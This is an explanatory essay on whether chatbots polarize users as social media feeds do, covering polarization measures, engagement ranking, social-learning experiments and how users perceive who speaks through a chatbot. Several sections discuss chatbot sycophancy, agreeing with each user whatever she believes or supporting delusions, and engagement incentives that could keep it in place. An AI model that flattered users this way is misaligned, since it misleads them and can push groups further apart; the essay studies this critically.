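# Whether chatbots polarize their users as social media does, and how a private conversation differs from a feed

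## The question and the dispute over it

Political polarization is the division of a society into groups that hold very different views, dislike one another, or both. Since the 2010s, researchers and commentators have argued about how much of it comes from social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok, where people read posts in a continuous list called a feed. Many people now also ask questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Half of American adults have used a chatbot and a quarter use one daily, according to a Pew survey from the spring of 2026 that Alex Kotran (2026) cites in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* That year, people began to argue publicly about whether chatbots drive their users apart, as many people think feeds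 do, or bring them together.

A voter might open a social media feed with no particular question in mind and find a dozen posts about immigration among the holiday photos. A cousin complains about the cost of housing asylum seekers, a former colleague shares a video of a raid with an angry caption, and a senator she does not follow attacks the other party. Each post shows a count of likes and replies. If she later asks a chatbot whether immigration lowers wages, she gets a few paragraphs that summarize the research and mention where economists disagree.

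A social media feed shows a user posts from many people, along with other people's public reactions. A chatbot gives her a single reply that nobody else sees. The platform chooses which posts to show her, whereas she requests the chatbot's answer and sets its topic. She also knows some of the people in the feed, or at least which side they are on, while the chatbot's reply comes from a company's product. The feed therefore gives her peer information, which is evidence about what members of her own or another group think, feel or approve of. She may close the app believing that her neighbors are angrier than they are. A chatbot's answer about wages may change her mind on that issue without changing her view of her neighbors.

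The contrast between a private conversation and a feed has exceptions. Users of X publicly ask Grok to settle arguments in the replies to other people's posts. A chatbot can also give users information about their peers' views, as a feed does, if they ask what Republicans or Democrats think about immigration.

### What counts as polarization

Issue polarization is a growing distance between groups' positions on policy questions. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so a person who gives her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the groups are, whatever the real distance. Attitude extremity is how far one person's position lies from the midpoint of an attitude scale.

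Persuasion is something else again. Suppose a survey asks how much immigration the country should allow, from 0 (none) to 10 (no limit). Two groups of equal size answer. Every member of group A picks 3 and every member of group B picks 7, so the gap is 4 and everyone stands 2 points from the midpoint. Now a chatbot persuades every person to move up by one point. The groups land on 4 and 8. Everyone has changed position, and the gap is still 4, so no issue polarization has occurred. Other patterns of movement have other results:

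| What happens | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Each group moves one point further its own way | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Each group moves one point toward the other | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Only group B uses the chatbot, and moves up one point | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way toward an expert view at 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

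A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can still widen the gap between two groups if only one of them uses it or believes it. And if everyone moves toward an expert view near one end of the scale, the groups come closer together, but the group that already leaned that way becomes more extreme.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a treatment that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A 0.2 SD effect on opinions about immigration counts as polarization only if it is a change in a gap.

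### How each medium could widen the gap

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. The software estimates how likely each user is to click, react to, reply to or share each available post, combines those estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Replies raise the score whether they are friendly or angry, so a post that starts a quarrel can rank highly.

A chatbot does not sort other people's posts in this way, but it could polarize users through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate them whether or not that is warranted. Suppose one user writes that immigrants take jobs from locals, another writes that immigration makes everybody richer, and each asks if that is right. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both, and each user moves further in the direction she already leaned, as in the third row of the table.

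Personalization, in which a chatbot changes its answers according to what it remembers or infers about the user, could have the same result even if the user states no opinion in the conversation. The chatbot might draw on a letter to a congressman that she once asked it to edit, for instance. Elizabeth Stiff and Dominique Lazanski (2026), in *AI and the Future of Finding Information*, discuss how such tailored realities could deepen polarization. But personalization need not flatter anyone. A chatbot that takes its examples from a farmer's work or a nurse's but reaches the same conclusion for both gives them no reason to diverge in their views.

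### The case for convergence

The journalist Dylan Matthews supplied the terms of the dispute in *Pro-social media*, early in 2026. A "diverging" medium gives people more varied accounts of the world than they had before, and their views of reality drift apart. Matthews counts social media as diverging, along with the printing press, which let Protestants spread their ideas widely and let readers compare contradictory texts. A "converging" medium makes the accounts people receive more alike. His main example is American network television. In the mid-1960s, nine in ten of the television sets in use at the dinner hour showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, a network gained little by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Matthews does not idealize the network era, in which the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for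 "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South.

Matthews gives two reasons for classing language models with network television. Companies train them on very similar collections of text, so rival products tend to agree. A given model also behaves much the same way with everyone until the user supplies some context. His example comes from X. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over. Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered no, though many of the people following the thread were conservatives who wanted a yes. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar replies.

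That example concerns what a video shows, which is a question of fact. Two people can accept the same estimate of how immigration affects wages and still want very different numbers of visas. A shared sense of reality would reduce issue polarization only to the extent that the groups disagree because they believe different facts, and its effect on how warmly they feel toward each other is even less direct.

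Sycophancy gives Matthews the most pause, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusion no longer gives everyone the same account. He is inclined to think that this happens to a minority of users, after they have given the model a lot of context, and that the prospect of paying huge sums to people it has hurt is pushing companies to train the behavior away. But he says he does not know this, and that such spirals may be more common than he thinks. Personalization raises a milder form of the same problem. Matthews sets aside users who write elaborate instructions for their models, since very few people do so, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations gathers context without any effort from the user.

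The philosopher Dan Williams built on Matthews in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay published on March 3, 2026. He argues that social media moved influence from experts and established gatekeepers to the general public, and that language models move it back. He calls them "a technocratising force" in a passage that Chris Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* In Williams's account, social media helped populists by exposing voters to popular views that elites had kept to the margins and by making it easier to organize around those views, more than by fooling people with fake news.

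AI companies hope to profit by making expert-level intelligence available to everyone, and Williams reasons that partisan or false answers would spoil that product and bring legal and reputational trouble. He also thinks that chatbots do some things better than human experts. According to a series on the essay by the news site Hvylya, he points out that they can answer a person's specific question from an enormous store of knowledge, do not tire of follow-up questions, and do not talk down to people. He cites evidence that they can weaken even conspiracy beliefs. Hvylya also reports that he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials.

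According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says his strongest reason for believing it is his own heavy use of language models. He accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that a narrower range of views has dangers. He also expects the effect to be modest. He thinks matching immigration policy more closely to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the information they receive.

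In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) predicts that AI will reduce experts' power, because a layperson who hears a famous doctor recommend a drug can now check the claim in plain language instead of deferring to the doctor's title. This is compatible with Williams's seemingly opposite forecast if Williams's "expert opinion" means the published consensus of a field and Page is describing the authority of individual experts. Roper is less hopeful, noting that a few companies control the models and that the training data include the prejudices of social media.

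John Burn-Murdoch brought data into the discussion on March 28, 2026, with a Financial Times article headed *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), group TikTok with the printing press as media that let more people publish and amplify radical voices. Radio and television favored elites and experts because they were expensive to enter, and he sees good reason to group chatbots with them. For evidence he used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and a simulation in which language models played the part of the users. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, toward more moderate views and closer to those of experts. These are separate claims, because moderate views match expert views only where experts stand near the middle of public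 opinion. The last row of the table above shows what can happen where they do not.

James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, replied in UnHerd (2026) that one model's effect on another is not a valid proxy for a model's effect on a person. He also objected that the article ignores sycophancy. The second objection matters more for polarization, because a chatbot that gave moderate answers to every neutral question could still push users' views further apart if it agreed with each user who stated a view.

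### The case that chatbots will go the way of feeds

William Brady and Eli Finkel, social psychologists at Northwestern University who study what social media feeds amplify, made the opposing case in June 2026 in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They describe polarization as a byproduct of the platforms' pursuit of advertising revenue, which depends on the time users spend. Facebook replaced its chronological feed with its first engagement-based ranking in 2009, and Twitter and YouTube followed similar paths. Moral outrage and conflict between groups held attention, so the ranking favored them. Users who won likes and shares for outrage learned to post more of it.

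Brady and Finkel see the same incentives arriving in AI. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of users of the free version had them. Within six weeks the advertisements were earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year, from over 600 advertisers. Google has told advertisers that it plans to bring advertisements to Gemini, and Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to target advertising on its platforms. OpenAI has promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel think this promise misses the point, because they expect the need for engagement to shape chatbots through many small design decisions, even if no advertiser influences a particular reply. Being challenged rarely keeps people coming back. Chatbots are already sycophantic, and a company that needs long sessions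 has a reason to keep them that way.

They also dispute how widely the results of the encouraging experiments apply. Chatbots in those studies reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but researchers had designed them to challenge users with evidence. A product tuned for engagement, they argue, would do the opposite.

The disagreement with Williams is therefore largely about which customers matter to AI companies. Kotran sides with Williams. He argues that these companies build first for businesses, and that lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers. Both kinds of revenue exist, and a company can tune its products differently for paying professionals and free users, so the incentives alone do not determine what a voter who uses the free version will get.

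Advertising cannot be the whole explanation either. Brady and Finkel note that broadcast television also made its money by selling attention, yet television is Matthews's best example of a medium that brought people together. One difference is that a network sent the same program to every household, while a feed can show each person something different. A chatbot can do either. The comparison with feeds holds if advertising pushes companies toward answers that vary with the user's politics, but a company whose chatbot gives everyone much the same answers could compete for attention as hard as CBS did without polarizing its users.

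Even then the parallel would be incomplete. Brady and Finkel argue that feeds do harm partly by overrepresenting extreme voices, which makes Americans think their fellow citizens are more hostile than they are. This effect on perceived polarization depends on seeing other people's posts. Flattery affects the user's confidence in her own opinion. It could make her more extreme, and perhaps more contemptuous of those who disagree, without giving her any new evidence of what they are like.

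Some researchers expect chatbots to have little effect on polarization in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them, because most people will keep following little political news and lasting shifts in public opinion are hard to produce. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes a model's ability to persuade someone in conversation from its influence in the real world. A chatbot tells a voter about immigration only if she asks, whereas her feed shows her posts about it unprompted.

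## How a biased feed can look like group consensus

People learn facts and social norms from one another, but on social media the platform's software chooses whom they see. According to the social-learning argument, this is how feeds polarize users. Ranking favors a group's more extreme members, so the posts users see are a biased sample. Users treat these posts as evidence of what their group believes and approves of, and they don't allow enough for the bias. Their perceived norm, which is their estimate of what is common or approved in the group, ends up more extreme than the real one, and they move toward it.

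The argument depends on all of these links. Users who correctly allowed for the feed's bias would not misjudge their group, and users who did not care what their group thought could misjudge it badly without changing their own views.

### Learning facts and fitting in

Suppose a user sees 40 members of her party post that a border policy has failed. She may reason that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, in which case she is learning from others. Or she may stay unsure but say the policy failed because she does not want to be the odd one out, in which case she is conforming. A reliable report on the policy could correct her if she was trying to learn, but if she was conforming, finding out that other members also have doubts would help more.

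*Feed for Good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose users want accurate information but also enjoy reading posts, saying what they sincerely think and agreeing with other people. In its main example, the debate over COVID-19 vaccines, users need the information to decide whether to get vaccinated. Only the enjoyment keeps them scrolling, so a platform that wants as much scrolling as possible fills each user's feed with more people like her than she would choose herself. As the platform grows, it can find ever closer matches, until her feed consists of near copies of her and she learns nothing from it. This result depends on the assumption that agreement is what holds users' attention, although posts that make people angry hold it too.

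Some of the evidence that people move toward a norm they have misjudged comes from outside politics. *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* reviews research showing that college students consistently overestimate how much their peers binge drink, and that students who overestimate it drink more themselves. In some studies, students drank less harmfully after learning the true figures, but an attempt to replicate that result failed. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (Benistant, Guigon and colleagues, 2026), volunteers played a cheating game among honest players and among dishonest ones. They cheated more when they learned that others were cheating, but playing among honest players did not change their behavior, so people may follow some norms more readily than others.

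The same two motives appear in social psychologists' two main explanations of group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after discussing the matter together. On the persuasive-arguments account, the members of a group that favors strict immigration limits mostly know arguments for strict limits, so each hears some new ones in the discussion and finds them persuasive. On the social-comparison account, each member wants to be at least as committed as the others to what the group values, and she shifts when she discovers that they are more committed than she had supposed. Experimenters can separate the accounts by letting people exchange arguments without revealing their positions, or reveal positions without giving arguments. They have found shifts under both arrangements, so both accounts can be right. A post in a feed often contains an argument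 and also reveals its author's position.

### What ranking selects

In an article for The Conversation, Brady explained why he expects a feed's ranking to select misleading people for users to learn from. He argues that humans evolved to pay special attention to PRIME information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional. This was useful in small communities, because successful people were worth copying, and noticing who broke moral rules helped the community to punish them and keep cooperating. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) found experimental evidence that people prefer to learn from those whom others respect or copy.

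Ranking posts by engagement promotes PRIME posts as a side effect, and people's old habits of learning from others then mislead them. For example, people can fake prestige online, and Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media* adds that extreme views can seem more common than they are when they regularly appear with many likes. Brady and his colleagues think platforms could limit PRIME posts without losing engagement, but in Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023), he says only that this could work in theory.

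Twitter's ranking favored much of what Brady describes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 SD, and angrier by 0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. Users were also less keen to see the ranked political tweets than the newest ones, so the ranking was not simply showing them the politics they wanted.

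Users can seldom see what a ranking has left out. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix describe a TikTok video from May 2024 in which a woman named Eli compared how the same public Instagram post appeared to her and to her boyfriend. In the post, a girl films herself waiting for a boyfriend who is late from golf. The top comments on Eli's screen called him rude. Eli's boyfriend saw top comments telling the girl to get a hobby. Eli looked for those comments on her own phone and could not find them. Each could have concluded that nearly everyone shared the view on their own screen.

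### Correcting too little for the filter

People often fail to correct for a filter even when they know exactly how it works. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn to test for selection neglect, the habit of treating a filtered sample as a fair one. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers according to that guess. If the participant had guessed high, it showed every remaining number above 100 and added lower ones only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

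In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. Participants could infer from the rule that both were below 100 and should count as 70 on average, which gives an estimate of 110. The four visible numbers average 130, and the median participant answered 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and its median answer was 110. Over eight rounds, participants' errors were roughly 40 to 60 percent as large as if they had ignored the hidden numbers.

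That average mixes two kinds of people, since 60 percent of participants were best described as correcting either fully or not at all. Feedback on earlier rounds did not reduce the neglect, and harder arithmetic increased it. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut it by about half, which suggests that many participants had not thought of them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

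Users of a real feed might do worse than Enke's participants, because nobody explains the ranking to them or pays them to be accurate. But real users know members of their group from work, family and the neighborhood, while the participants had only the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of a group's members are at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the other 40 percent are at 10, so the true average is 7.6. If the ranking shows posts from members at 10 four times as readily as posts from members at 6, a feed of 22 posts will have 16 from members at 10 and 6 from members at 6. The extreme members are 40 percent of the group but fill 73 percent of the feed, and a user who assumes the feed is representative of the group will infer an average of 8.9.

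Suppose also that every user moves a fifth of the way toward the average she infers for her own group. A user at 6 would move to 6.3 after a fair sample of posts, but she moves to 6.6 after the biased feed. The other group is a mirror image, with 60 percent at 4 and 40 percent at 0. Its true average is 2.4, but its members infer 1.1 from their feed, so a user at 4 moves to 3.4 instead of 3.7. The two moderates, who began 2 points apart, end up 3.2 points apart after the biased feeds, compared with 2.6 after fair samples.

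| | Fair sample | Biased feed, user corrects for half the error | Biased feed, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average that the first group's members infer | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.91 |
| New position of a user who began at 6 | 6.32 | 6.45 | 6.58 |
| New position of a user who began at 4 | 3.68 | 3.55 | 3.42 |
| Gap between these two users | 2.64 | 2.90 | 3.16 |
| Gap between the averages of the two groups | 5.20 | 5.46 | 5.72 |

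The group averages start 5.2 points apart. With fair samples, each group becomes more uniform but the gap stays the same, because the members at 10 move inward just enough to balance the moderates who move outward. Conformity widens the gap only when combined with the filter, which adds about half a point in this example.

Over time the mistaken estimate could come true. If the same people kept their fourfold advantage and everyone kept moving toward what the feed suggested, the whole first group would end up at 8.9 and the whole second group at 1.1, 7.8 points apart. The example shows how the argument works, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because the fourfold advantage and the one-fifth step are invented and real opinions have many other influences.

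A user who knows how strongly the feed favors posts from people at 10 can correct for it. She divides their 16 posts by four, compares the resulting 4 with the 6 posts from people at 6, and recovers the true split of 40 to 60. But an ordinary user has no way to look up the factor of four. If she realizes that the feed exaggerates but thinks the factor is only two, she counts 8 against 6 and infers an average of 8.3.

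### Friends who keep quiet

Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022), in *Learning from Shared News*, show that people can reach opposite conclusions if they even slightly misjudge how their news is filtered. In their model, people want to know which of two claims is true, and all receive first-hand news of the same quality from unbiased sources. They also get news from friends. Some friends pass on everything they read, while "dogmatic" friends pass on only news that favors one claim. A person who fully understands her friends' habits is not systematically misled, because she knows that a dogmatic friend who is silent may be withholding news against his claim. Someone who underestimates how often her friends receive news can be misled, because she assumes that a silent friend had nothing to share.

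In an example with invented numbers, a woman wonders whether a vaccine harms children, when in fact it is safe. Each day, she and each of her friends have an 80 percent chance of coming across an article, and 60 percent of articles point to the truth. One friend shares only articles that suggest harm, so he shares something on 32 percent of days. She thinks he comes across articles on only 50 percent of days, so she expects him to share on 20 percent of days if the vaccine is safe and 30 percent if it is harmful. His actual rate therefore looks to her like evidence of harm. Her own reading is enough to outweigh one such friend but not two. With two, she grows more certain over time that the vaccine is harmful.

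If the articles were better and pointed to the truth 90 percent of the time, the friend would share on only 8 percent of days. That is close to the 5 percent she would expect if the vaccine were safe and far from the 45 percent she would expect if it were harmful, so she would reach the right answer despite her mistake about him. Bowen and colleagues conclude that people polarize in this way only when the quality of news is low enough. But improving the news can increase polarization at first, because when most people are wrong, somewhat better news corrects only some of them.

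The researchers compared their model with American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 29 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats thought so. In the simulations, modest misperceptions and slightly unbalanced circles of friends could reproduce this split, provided that the news was poor. The match shows that this mechanism could have produced the trend, but so could other causes, such as party leaders taking different sides on the issue during those years.

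### Experiments with artificial feeds

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports the most direct test with human participants, a set of four experiments with 7,295 people in total. The researchers ranked political posts by engagement on a simulated platform. Posts that were moral, emotional or aligned with the participant's own group were overrepresented in the feed, and participants overestimated how normal it was to post such things. These overestimates statistically accounted for participants' greater intention to post that way themselves.

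A "bridging" algorithm, which favors posts approved by both sides, reduced this material, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was. They seem to have assumed that whatever mix they saw was representative, as selection neglect would predict. But the norm in question was about how people post, and a user may conclude that her party expects anger without changing her mind about how many visas to issue. Brady has since studied the question with real users in an eight-week trial on Bluesky, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

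Jason Burton and two colleagues measured beliefs about the issues themselves, as the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts. Personalized engagement ranking, which picked posts approved by the participant's own political side, led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Participants nevertheless rated those feeds as more insightful.

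A feed of three posts was therefore enough to make a difference, at least for a few minutes. The effects varied considerably by topic, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). Because the posts were arguments, participants may have changed their views in response to a one-sided selection of reasons, as the persuasive-arguments account would predict, without concluding anything about what their group thought.

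Outside the laboratory, there is little sign that social media misleads people about facts in general. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) followed two large panels and tracked their online activity, one for the 2020 election and the other for the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that social media use had minimal effects on misperceptions. This is evidence against the part of the argument about learning facts from others. We can infer less from it about conformity, since a person can know who won an election and still overestimate how angry her party is about it.

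### Opponents at their worst

The user in the worked example sees only posts from her own side, but real feeds also contain opponents' posts, often the most extreme ones. This is a problem for the argument, because if people moved toward the average of everything they saw, extreme posts from the other side would pull them back toward the middle. Suppose half the posts in her feed came from the mirror-image group, ranked with the same bias. The average of the whole feed would be 5, and a user at 6 would move to 5.8, closer to her opponents.

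The argument therefore works only if people take their own group as a guide and give much less weight to the other group. This assumption fits the social-comparison account, since people compare themselves with those they want to resemble. It fits the persuasive-arguments account less well, because a good argument from an opponent should also persuade readers, unless they dismiss it without considering it.

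Opponents' posts may matter more for affective polarization. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that users felt 0.17 SD worse about the opposing side and only 0.08 SD better about their own after reading the ranked tweets than after reading the newest ones. The researchers also re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Hostility fell, almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Twitter's ranking had thus been showing people insults from their opponents that they would rather not have read. The researchers asked about feelings tweet by tweet, so they could not tell whether the feelings lasted.

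Posts like these could also raise perceived polarization. A user who took both groups' feeds in the example as representative would think the groups were 7.8 points apart, when they were really 5.2 apart. This mistake could make her dislike the other group more without changing her own view on immigration. A rise in hostility is therefore weak evidence that users have misjudged their own side.

### Echo chambers without a ranking algorithm

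Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, question whether ranking is mainly to blame. They simulated a small platform with 500 users, each a language model playing a person whose background came from a large American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the agents wrote posts about news headlines, reposted one another and chose whom to follow. About 92 percent of follows were between agents of the same party. A tenth of the agents had 75 to 80 percent of all followers. More partisan agents had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

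Larooij and Törnberg describe this basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each ten-post timeline consisted of high-engagement posts from accounts the agent did not follow. In a better test, they filled those places with posts in chronological order. Attention became much less concentrated, and the most popular agent had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the agents kept to their own party as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when nothing else is amplified.

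They tried five other changes. Showing agents more posts from the opposing party had little effect. Favoring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence, and raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8 percent to 13 percent. But it also concentrated attention on a small number of posts.

These results are compatible with the social-learning argument. Bowen and colleagues' model contains no ranking software, and a user who mostly follows her own party has filtered her own feed, a filter she can overlook as easily as one that a company applies. But if the simulation is right, a platform could switch off engagement-based ranking and its users would still see an unrepresentative sample. A correlation of 0.1 is also weak, so the simulation gives little support to an advantage as large as the fourfold one in the worked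 example. Larooij and Törnberg recorded who followed and reposted whom, so their results don't show whether such a network makes anyone's opinions more extreme.

How closely the agents resemble people is also uncertain. A language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real one would. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad pattern from two other language models, but they caution that such models can carry social biases and offer their findings as a starting point. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), extra news posts changed engagement with news in the same direction in a simulation with 13,835 agents as in a comparable study of people. That is some reason to trust simulations of how people react to posts, but the comparison did not test how they choose whom to follow.

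Other modelers have reached different answers with different assumptions. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* reviews two of these studies. Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on how the modeler assumes they influence one another. Geschke and colleagues concluded that echo chambers arise from human thinking and that filtering technology amplifies them. Extreme attitudes can develop even without a filter. In the two models in *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (2023), agents consult plentiful, unbiased information but become extreme because they give more weight to whatever supports the view they already hold.

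## What changes when the speaker is a company's chatbot

A feed can mislead a user about what her party thinks because members of her party wrote the posts. The political scientist Henry Farrell considers this more important than any direct change in users' own beliefs. "The more important change is to our beliefs about what other people think," he writes in a January 2025 essay quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. When the user asks a chatbot about immigration, the reply comes from a company's software, not from members of her party.

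One argument that chatbots will not polarize people as feeds do is that users know a company makes the chatbot, so they hear it as the company's representative. From a slanted answer about immigration, a user learns something about the company, perhaps that its managers lean left or want to avoid bad publicity, but not how many people in her party favor strict limits, because the company would have given the same answer whatever they favored. Her view of her party's norm doesn't change, so she has nothing new to conform to. She may also give the answer little weight, as she would a spokesperson's.

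Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user thinks it equally likely that immigration lowers wages and that it does not. If an economist who gets such questions right 80 percent of the time tells her that it does not, she should become 80 percent confident of that. Now suppose she instead hears this answer from a chatbot whose maker prefers it, and that the chatbot would give it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 70 percent of the time if it were false. She should then become only 56 percent confident. The argument therefore implies that the chatbot should change her opinion less than the economist would. It also implies that the reply should not change her perceived norm, her estimate of her party's views, because neither of the chatbot's percentages depends on what her party thinks.

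The Financial Times article that Language Log reproduces comes close to this argument by grouping chatbots with broadcasters, since a broadcaster does not speak for the viewer's friends either. Brady and Finkel reject the objection that chatbots are conversational tools and not social networks, because they think the business model matters more than the technology. They add that chatbots speak in the first person, adapt to users' reactions as they happen and are trusted in a way that a Facebook feed never was. If they are right about trust, users will not discount what a chatbot tells them, but this reply does not address the point about peers.

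Users have a factual basis for attributing a chatbot's answer to the company behind it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that speak with a single voice and traces the design back to help desks and customer-service bots. Developers often describe a chatbot's intended character in one central document, called a constitution or a model spec. The review also cites Buyl and colleagues, who compared 19 models and found that the models reflected their creators' ideologies. A slanted answer can therefore be evidence about the company, but the argument also requires users to treat it that way.

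### Whom users think they are addressing

People apply social rules to computers even when they know they are using a machine. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people do this because they are responding to the computer itself or because they have an unseen programmer in mind. In their first study, every participant had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were interacting with the software's programmers. If people normally think of the programmer, this label should make no difference, but the two groups responded differently. In a second study, the researchers replaced the programmer with a "networker," an imagined person in another room, and the groups again responded differently. Sundar and Nass concluded that people treat the computer as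 an independent source of information.

That result counts somewhat against the idea that users see the company as the speaker by default. It fits better with the claim about peers, since a user who responds to the machine itself is not thinking about her party either. But the result may not apply to chatbots, because a programmer is not a company, the computers of 2000 could not discuss immigration policy, and a chatbot's users see its brand name whenever they open it.

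Later research suggests that many users have no settled idea of whom they are talking to. The media scholar Simone Natale observes that people can talk to voice assistants without deciding whether they are addressing a machine or a person. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that people who use language models over long periods switch between treating them as tools and as humanlike partners, and that switching helps them keep relying on the model despite its risks. It also cites research in which people forgave a system's errors more readily when they saw it as a social actor capable of missteps. A user might likewise excuse a chatbot's slanted answer as a mistake, whereas the same answer from a spokesperson would confirm her suspicions.

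Other users see chatbots as neutral. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that people consider chatbots less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources. They are therefore less resistant to hearing views they do not share, which is close to the opposite of discounting. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) describes an early sign of a related attitude. Some users of the most capable models stop expecting human limitations and want only speed and precision, so they see humility and tact as a waste of time. Users who think they are consulting a superhuman expert have little reason to ask whose interests the answer serves.

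In interviews for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, one voter wanted to know the vested interests of the people behind it, and another wanted an outside company to certify that it was neutral. These reactions fit the argument, but people choosing whom to vote for have an unusually strong reason to be on guard. A user who asks about wages while writing an essay may not think about the company at all.

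#### A summary of what everyone writes

A user might also take the chatbot's answer as a summary of what people in general have written. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare language models to market prices, which compress the knowledge and preferences of many buyers and sellers into one number and lose most of the detail. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through the software, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

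A user who thinks of the chatbot's answer as a summary of what people have written could treat it as information about her peers. If the answer favors more immigration, she could infer that most people who write about immigration favor more of it. She would still learn little about her own party, because the summary mixes everyone together. The summary is also a poor measure of opinion. After a model has learned from a large body of text, companies train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues in which this training cut the variety of models' answers by about half and moved them further from the real spread of human views. They also review a study in which Shi and Haupt used models to simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers, and the models produced agreement on questions that divide the profession.

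A user who makes this mistake would probably think people agree more than they do, whereas a feed that favors extreme posts makes the parties look further apart than they are.

#### A friend or a partisan

Some users come to regard a chatbot as a friend. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the writer James Gleick discusses the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who published two essays in May 2026 about his long conversations with Claude. Dawkins had come to think of Claude as a friend. When it responded to the text of a novel he was writing, he told it that it was conscious, even if it did not know this. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites evidence that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to see it as a friend. How companies present their products may play a part. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*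 (2025) found that presentation affects what people believe the models' minds can do.

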